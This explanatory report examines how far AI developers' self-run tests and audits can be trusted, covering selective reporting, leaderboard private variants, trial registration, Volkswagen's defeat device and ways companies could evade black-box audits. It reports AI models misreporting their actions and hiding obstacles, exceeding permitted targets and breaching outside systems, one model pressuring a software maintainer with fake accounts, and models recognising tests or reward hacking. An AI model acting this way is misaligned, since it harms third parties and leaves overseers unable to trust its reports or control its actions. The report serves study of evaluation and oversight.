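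OpenAI also changes its tests often, which makes it harder to follow a capability over time. With Astra, it retired two biology tests because their design was flawed and two cybersecurity tests because they had become too easy for models. It also replaced a third cybersecurity test with newer ones. OpenAI added more tests in the GPT-6.2 system card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. Using unpublished data is a good way to guard against memorised answers, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

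The card provides even less evidence that the safeguards work. It contains a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leaders used when deciding that the protections were sufficient for release. OpenAI withholds the full report partly because it could help attackers, but an independent organisation could still read it and publish an opinion.

### Are self-run tests worthless?

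Several of OpenAI's test results in 2026 were inconvenient for the company, which suggests that developers' tests can be more than advertising. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that, after internal tests of its unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The company wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before. When it released Astra, it confirmed the Critical rating, which none of its models had reached before.

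The outside evidence in the same card was milder. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own staff, who watched Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system. They had the resources for long runs with many agents, and they published the damaging result.

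A month later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. In internal tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also worse about going ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

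Test results led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside the company forced it to. Critics in 2025 had doubted that such results would do much to change companies' release decisions. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, however, because it still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. The cancelled model had also failed alignment tests, so the decision reveals little about how OpenAI would treat a borderline result on biological weapons.

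It is also unclear what standard a model must meet to be released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the newer model's card, notes that OpenAI found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". This sounds close to the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra being shelved. The newer model may have been much less dishonest, but outsiders can't confirm this without comparable published figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting several bad results plainly but doubted that its extra precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

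The incidents of 2026 are a stronger argument against relying on these tests. Over the summer, several developers' AI agents did things their makers had not anticipated, including breaking into outside systems. An OpenAI test model breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the breach when presenting GPT-6 Astra, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. The capability tests had measured whether a model could help someone attack a computer system, but in these incidents the agents attacked without anyone asking them to.

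OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, described safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of those models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the July release, did so in 48% of cases. The test ran without the public product's safeguards, so the result doesn't directly contradict the July claim. But those safeguards were designed for customer use, and the breach came from a model that OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing only after the breach.

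An independent tester might well have missed this danger too, since nobody can test for a problem they haven't thought of. But more testers with different ideas would have been more likely to think of it. On the new test, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted targets in 0% of cases. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

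## What happens when only some results are published

A developer that tests its own model can repeat a test, or test several versions of the model, and publish only the score it likes best. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. Readers get the wrong idea of the model even if every published number is accurate, and for the simplest kind of selection, anyone can calculate the size of the error.

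### The best of several scores

Suppose a model can answer exactly half of all questions of some kind, and its developer tests it on 200 of them. The score will usually be a little above or below 50% by chance. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely such scores vary, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose the developer runs the test twice, with new questions each time, and reports the higher score. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias is half the expected gap. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 2σ/√π on average, so reporting the higher one adds a bias of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

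With N runs, the best score is at most *x* only if all N scores are. If F(*x*) is the chance that one run scores at most *x*, the chance for the best of N is F(*x*) multiplied by itself N times. The average gain from reporting only the best is then

expected gain = ∫ (F(*x*) − F(*x*)ᴺ) d*x*

F(*x*) is a probability, so multiplying it by itself can only make it smaller or leave it at 0 or 1. The gain is therefore positive whenever there are at least two runs and the scores vary at all. For a bell curve, the 200-question test gives these averages:

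| Runs | Gain | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 57.1% | 42.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. The table assumes the runs are independent. A developer that reuses the same 200 questions will get less varied results across runs, so it will gain less by picking which run to publish.

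The last column matters for dangerous-capability tests, where a low score suits the developer. If the threshold for concern were 45% and the model's true score were 50%, the lowest of ten runs would on average fall just under the threshold. Similarly, if a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of risky requests, the lowest rate from ten tests of 200 requests each will be about 7% on average.

Developers more often choose between different versions of a model than between repeat tests of one version. When they choose between versions, some of the gain in score reflects real ability. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true abilities and σ that of the luck in testing them. If both follow bell curves, the share of the gain that reflects real ability is τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are equal, half the gain is luck. A fresh test of the chosen version would on average give its true score,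 provided the developer publishes that result whatever it is.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them.

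Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found some companies testing many unreleased models on the site under code names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 of these contests and asked the models who had made them. They attributed ten private variants to Google, seven to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Adding a separate leaderboard for models that read images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models don't always identify their makers correctly.

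A company could keep its weaker variants' scores private and release the variant that scored highest. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with that result. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

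Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and made the models in the experiment. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the spread of ability in the simulation was arbitrary, that any provider could test several variants, and that a public policy had covered such tests since March 2024. It estimated the selection bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

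The operators are roughly right about the effect of luck alone. Singh and colleagues' own formula gives a standard deviation of 6.3 points for a score after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points and the best of 27 about 13. But the overlapping margins do not rebut the researchers' point, because if chance can separate identical models by four places, a company that may submit several copies and keep one has an advantage.

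Luck cannot account for most of the 50-point gain. A gain that large from 20 variants implies a total standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for about three of the 50 points, and the rest would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. LMArena considers this a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model".

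That defence works if people get the version that voters liked, and if voters' taste is a good guide to quality. Neither assumption was safe with Llama 4. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, just behind Google's best model. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for conversation. When the leaderboard site tested the released version, that version ranked below several older models.

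In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the contests and promised to tighten their policy. Collecting more votes on the customised version would not have revealed the problem, because its score was probably a fair measure of how much people liked that version.

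Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses part of this problem. A company that wants a score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and the site removes the model if they turn out to differ. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If the old votes still count, new ones reduce the bias from luck only gradually. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about three-fifths of that bias, or roughly seven of the operators' 11 points.

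Under the 2026 policy, companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither rule. In 2025 the operators had stressed that they publish only the released model's score. Willison objected that this is what lets a company choose its best variant and hide the other results. A reader who sees a first-place score still can't tell how many variants the company tested.

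Other testers have stricter rules. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, promises not to "withhold, edit, or delay testing results at any sponsor's request". If Arena adopted such a rule, companies might submit fewer unfinished models, and its users would lose the chance to try them early.

### What developers leave out

Most published scores come from tests that no leaderboard operator monitors. Readers of these scores would want to know how the developer ran the test and whether anyone else got the same result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with them.

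In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The settings most often missing were the maximum length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary between runs. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. Some settings may have been lost when the researchers gathered results from many websites, but that would not obviously affect developers' entries more than outsiders'.

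Only 1.8% of the combinations had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Chance explains some of these differences, since two honest runs of the 200-question test above would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Different settings would explain more. Reuel and colleagues also report a much lower rate, 7.2%, across all the combinations with more than one reporting party. They don't say whether developers' scores tended to be higher than outsiders', so the figures show that it matters who runs a test, but not that developers inflate their results.

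Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Lin and Lin (2026, *Balance of Benchmarks*) arranged developers' published scores in a grid of 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the cells contained a score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models itself, had filled 64.2% of its own grid, which has only 14 benchmarks. An empty cell usually has an innocent explanation, such as a benchmark that didn't exist when the developer released the model, but with so many gaps, a few left on purpose would be hard to notice.

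Even a detailed technical report may not show how much a result depended on luck. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only four mentioned more than one training run. A single run is understandable, since repeating the training of a large model can cost millions of dollars, but readers then can't estimate how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again. Developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only eight of the reports.

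The reports also contained 73 claims that some new feature of the design or training was an improvement. For 19 of these, the developers had compared models with and without the feature while keeping size and data the same. Another 20 came with comparisons in which other things changed too, and 34 came with no comparison. Türkoğlu notes that an untested claim may still be true. The exact counts may be off because language models coded the claims. Two did the coding, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that their quotations were real.

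### Checking a developer's claim from public evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The company described "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Such a claim can attract customers as well as alarm regulators, so outsiders had reason to check it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations had also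 started spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Part of the public argument came from confusion between two versions of Mythos. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. The scores were also hard to combine because most benchmarks counted success on a single attempt, while one of OpenAI's counted success in any of 12 attempts and one of Anthropic's in any of eight.

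Epoch AI therefore confirmed half of Anthropic's claim and left the other half open. It could do this partly because some of the evidence did not come from developers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had also found "a step up over previous frontier models". But many of the other scores came from system cards, and Epoch AI could not include tests that developers had run but not reported.

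### What silence should tell a reader

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory that buyers should assume the worst when a seller knows a product's quality but doesn't disclose it. Both theories predict that nearly every seller will disclose because buyers make this assumption.

Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers can stay silent but can't lie. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by disclosing. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. That would lower the average among silent sellers to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers would know that any silent seller had a 1.

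If this worked for AI, nobody would need to force developers to publish. It depends on several conditions, however:

- buyers know that the seller has the information;
- disclosing it costs nothing;
- the seller can't lie about it;
- everyone agrees which results are good;
- buyers are suspicious enough.

Buyers often don't know whether an AI developer has any test results to publish. Suppose five of ten developers never ran a test, the other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the untested models would also average 3. If the developers that scored 1 and 2 stay silent, buyers can't tell them from the five that never tested, and the models of all seven silent developers average 2.57. The developer with a 2 is therefore better off staying silent, while the developer with a 3 is still better off publishing. Bad results stay hidden even if every buyer reasons perfectly. New York employers that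 post no bias audit benefit from the same doubt, since they may have no tool to audit.

Readers also disagree about which results are good. A customer who wants to secure a computer network may hope for a high hacking score, while a regulator may fear one. If a developer leaves the score out, the customer could suspect that the model is weak, and the regulator could suspect that it is dangerous. Publishing also carries risks, because details of a biological test could help an attacker and rivals can learn from almost anything a developer publishes.

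*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. The game met the theory's conditions almost perfectly, except for those that depended on the players' own judgement.

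Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted the guessers' behavior accurately on average, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice.

Professional buyers and regulators may be more suspicious than players in a laboratory, but the players knew that a number existed and what range it came from. Readers of a system card often don't know this about a test result. They also get little feedback that might make them suspicious, because a withheld result seldom comes out later. VoxEU, a website for economic research, concludes from such studies that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

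### Antidepressants and the regulator's file

Medicine had the same problem, and researchers could measure it because a regulator held a complete list of the trials. A company seeking U.S. approval for a new drug must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that went badly. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files with the results published in medical journals.

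"Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" covers 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of these. Of the 36 the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and three appeared as negative. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, but the published trials overstated their effect by about a third.

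The researchers would have struggled to spot even the 11 rewritten trials without the FDA's record of what each trial was originally meant to measure.

The rules changed in the years between the older and newer drugs. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its organisers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. In 2007 Congress required companies to register many trials and post their results. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of these trials negative or questionable. Journals had reported seven of the 15 accurately, six remained unpublished, and two looked positive in print. Published results still overstated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much in absolute terms as before.

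That is a clear improvement, but most of the unfavourable trials were still missing or misleading. The comparison also can't show how much of the change came from registration, since companies were facing lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials during the same period.

### Registering AI tests in advance

An AI developer could register a test in much the same way, by filing a dated plan before running it. The plan would have to be specific enough that the developer couldn't reinterpret it later:

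| What a drug trial registers | What an AI test would register |
|---|---|
| The drug and the dose | The exact model version, and which safeguards are on |
| The number of patients | The number of questions, attempts and repeat runs |
| The main outcome | The scoring rule, and the result that would count as dangerous |
| A date for reporting | A date for reporting every registered run, including those of abandoned versions |

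Under such a rule, a company with 27 private variants would have 27 entries on the register, and readers could account for the selection. A developer also couldn't set a danger threshold after seeing the score. The STREAM standard already includes a question about advance registration, but Reuel and colleagues searched their collection of results for links to registered plans and found none.

Registering every test would be impractical, because developers constantly test unfinished versions of a model during training, mostly just to find bugs. A workable rule could cover the tests that a developer intends to cite in a sales claim or a safety decision, and require the developer to state how many times it had already run the same test. Developers could still explore freely, as medical researchers do, as long as they labelled the results exploratory. For dangerous subjects, they could file the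 test plan confidentially with a regulator and publish only the fact that it exists.

Registering tests in advance would work less well for AI than for drug trials, because an AI test is easy to run in secret. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so many people know about it. An AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test as if it had not started. A register would still help a little, because a developer hiding earlier runs would have to make a false statement rather than just leave them out, and an employee could report it.

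Registration would work much better where an outsider controls the test. Arena knows about every private variant it has tested, just as the FDA knew about every trial in its files, and could publish the full list. A tester that keeps its questions secret and runs them itself can also count the attempts. When a developer writes a test and runs it on its own computers, nobody outside the company has such a list.

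## Systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

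The test results were genuine, because the cars ran cleanly in the laboratory, and it made little difference who ran the test. Yacobucci told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015) that carmakers had to keep testing their cars after production, and that the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme revealed a problem. European governments relied more on their own testing before cars went on sale, and they also missed the problem.

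Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable equipment to three diesel cars and drive them around California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the cars were also tested in a state laboratory so the researchers could compare the results. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, met its targets, which suggests that Volkswagen could have too.

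The gap between road and laboratory emissions did not prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder, one of the university's researchers, said that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not be surprising. Volkswagen's gap was much larger, but the company at first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. Federal and California regulators needed further, non-standard tests to find the hidden software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

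An AI company could do the same thing more easily, by answering the auditor's queries with one model and its customers' with another. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company having planned it. Proof that the auditor tested the deployed model would rule out a swap but not this second problem, which needs a different remedy.

### What a limited number of queries can certify

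Many auditors have only black-box access, which means they can send a system inputs and see its outputs but can't look inside. Suppose such an auditor is examining a hiring tool, *h*, that answers yes or no for each possible applicant. The auditor measures fairness by the demographic parity gap:

gap(*h*) = share of men the tool accepts − share of women the tool accepts

The auditor can make only *B* queries, which it uses to test the hiring tool *h* on a set of applicants, *S*. After the audit, the company deploys a tool *h′*. The only constraint is that *h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every applicant *x* in *S*, because the auditor could repeat those queries and notice a change. The two tools may disagree on every other applicant.

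A random sample is enough to estimate the gap of the tool under audit. Guaranteeing anything about the deployed tool is much harder, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They prove that if the company's models can produce any pattern of answers, the gaps still possible after the audit span a range of

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

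Suppose an auditor queries 100 men and 100 women from a pool of 1,000 each. The company can still accept or reject all of the other 900 men, so the men's acceptance rate can vary by up to 0.9, and the same is true for the women. The gap between the two rates can therefore vary over a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2 (from −1 to 1). This range depends on how many people of each sex the auditor queries, but not on which ones, so by this measure no method of choosing them is better than random sampling.

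Real models can't fit every pattern, but Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can match the audited answers and still sort nearly everyone else by sex. They also measured the remaining range for four common types of model on three datasets, auditing a tenth of each. Simple linear models left only a small range on the two larger datasets, while more flexible tree-based models left almost the full range on two of the three datasets.

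Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, asked how much worse the gap can get in one direction. Suppose men are the favoured group, and let *N* be the number of men the audited tool rejects plus the number of women it accepts. These are the people whose results the company would have to reverse to increase the gap. Whatever the auditor does, the company can increase the gap by at least

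(*N* − *B*) ÷ size of the larger group

If the audited tool accepts 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women, its gap is zero and *N* is 1,000. After 200 queries, the company can still increase the gap by 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. It could deploy a tool that accepts 90% of men and 10% of women but gives the same answers as the audited tool to all 200 queries. The bound falls to zero only with 1,000 queries, half of the pool.

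This calculation assumes that the auditor uses every query on someone whose result the company would want to reverse. A typical random sample of 200 would allow a gap of up to 0.9, so choosing well helps a little. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because the range of possible gaps is 1.8 wide in both cases. The well-chosen sample allows less discrimination against women but more against men (−1.0 to 0.8, compared with −0.9 to 0.9 for the random sample).

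Verma and colleagues also tried the attack with ordinary statistical models and neural networks. The increase was always smaller than the theoretical bound, because these models can't produce every pattern of answers. Larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

Both papers analyse the worst case and provide no evidence that companies do this. They show that a certificate based on queries alone can establish very little about a tool the company may replace. New York's preference for historical data helps because records of real applicants come from the tool the employer used, provided the file is genuine. An auditor who can inspect the model, or who has proof from secure hardware of which model is running, also has more evidence than these theorems assume.

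### Checking the answers against something else

A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can cheat during the audit by changing its answers to those queries and leaving its product as it is. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. As a result, the platform looked cleaner in the regulators' searches than it was overall.

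One way to detect altered answers is to use prior knowledge. The auditor collects examples with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter should obviously allow, and becomes suspicious if the company's answers disagree with too many of them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows the auditor's examples, because it can then pick answers that look fair and also match them. The auditor therefore can't rely on a public benchmark to catch a company that is determined to cheat.

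Even with private examples, the auditor must decide how much disagreement to tolerate. A loose limit lets more manipulation through, while a strict one may flag an honest company whose tool is merely unusual. The method also works better for judging whether a post is harmless, which people can often agree on, than for choosing which of 500 applicants to interview, where there is no established set of correct answers.

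Another option is a **second data source** that the company doesn't control, like the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars. Regulators often get a special interface for audits and can compare its output with what ordinary users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one, according to Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Such discrepancies can also come from technical faults, but an auditor with only one interface would not have seen them.

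The second source can contain errors if the auditor knows how common they are. In one experiment with American census data, the researchers matched records from the two sources partly by guessing people's sex from their names, and the guesses were right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks among 750 queries, they detected manipulation 70% of the time. At that accuracy, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, compared with about 19 for a company that had altered a tenth of the answers.

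The auditor must get the rate of matching errors from a source other than the company. Otherwise the company can overstate the rate and blame discrepancies on matching errors. For the same reason, financial auditors insist that banks send confirmations directly to them, not through the client.

### Hidden items with known answers

An auditor can also mix **hidden items** into the audit. These are queries for which the auditor already knows the deployed system's answers, perhaps from using it as an ordinary customer. If the company changes any of those answers, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

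Suppose the company alters 5% of its answers and the auditor checks 60 hidden items. Each item has a 95% chance of escaping alteration, so the chance that all 60 escape is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore detects the manipulation with a probability of about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. This calculation assumes that:

- the company can't tell the hidden items from the others;
- each answer has the same chance of alteration, independently of the rest;
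- the auditor is right about what the deployed system would answer;
- an honest system always gives the same answer to the same query, so a single mismatch is proof.

Suppose the company can spot some hidden items and leave them alone. Godinot and colleagues account for this in their 2026 paper with a factor *q*, the probability that a hidden item stays hidden. If the company alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* hidden items, the chance of detection is

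1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

With *q* at 0.8, the value they use in their examples, the 95% falls to 91%. With *q* at 0.5 it falls to 78%.

The size of the lie matters more. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to hide part of a parity gap, a company must alter at least that part multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people, the numbers work out as follows:

| Amount of the gap hidden | 200 men and 200 women | 360 men and 40 women |
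|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 20 altered answers, 95% chance of detection | 4 altered answers, 45% |
| 1 percentage point | 2 altered answers, 26% | 1 altered answer, 14% |

The table uses 60 perfectly hidden items, which work well against a large lie in a balanced audit but poorly if the lie or one of the groups is small. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers among 400, the auditor would need to know the right answers for 311 of them, and so would have little need for the company's answers.

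Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger pool of queries than the auditor will read. The auditor then reads a random part of the pool using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps a database's owner from learning which entries someone has read. A cheating company would have to falsify answers throughout the pool, since it wouldn't know which ones the auditor would read.

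They calculated the benefit for several datasets, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its gap. In the best case, race in predictions of reoffending, 50 hidden items raised the chance of detection from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. In the worst case, a collection of social media posts in which one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Hidden items would be hard to use in the audits this report covers. Job applicants rarely see their scores, so an auditor posing as one would learn little about how a hiring tool scores people. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove that a chatbot behaves differently when tested, and the auditor would have to compare rates over many answers.

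### When the model recognises the test

None of these defences deals with a model that changes its own behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may mention the test in its written reasoning, but sometimes researchers have to infer that it noticed. A model can also cheat on a test, for example by looking up the answer or tampering with the scoring. This is often called reward hacking, and a model can do it without suspecting that it is being tested.

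| Result | If the model recognised the test | If the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| It behaved well | Weaker evidence | Misleading, if the testers missed the cheating |
| It scored low on a dangerous ability | Weaker, because it may have held back | Little affected, because cheating usually raises scores |
| It scored high on a dangerous ability | Little affected | Weaker, because it may not have done the work itself |
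| It behaved badly | Still important evidence | The cheating is itself bad behaviour |

Developers report some measurements of test awareness in their system cards. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase more to the newer model's more frequent and differently worded refusals than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. The increase alone is therefore a weak reason to distrust the model's good test results.

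Comments also miss any awareness that the model does not state in its text. Failure First, another unofficial analysis of the card, gives a figure of about 29% for such unstated awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a random 29% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 7.1% instead of 10%, which is a modest error.

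Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, the clear cases of recognition came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, which may be the ones most likely to tempt a model into misbehaving. If a model recognised only the 10% of tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, and behaved well in those, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of zero. Readers therefore can't judge how far to trust a clean result from an average awareness rate alone. The developer would also have to report the rate for each kind of scenario.

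### The British investigation of October 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an unusual chance to study a model that was wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

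The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by recreating the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its work so far and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the attack.

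After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models, all Anthropic's.

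These results undermine the excuse that the model thought nobody would get hurt. They also weaken favourable results based on asking a model what it would do. Financial auditors are not allowed to rely solely on what a company's staff tell them, and the same caution seems sensible with a model's answers about itself.

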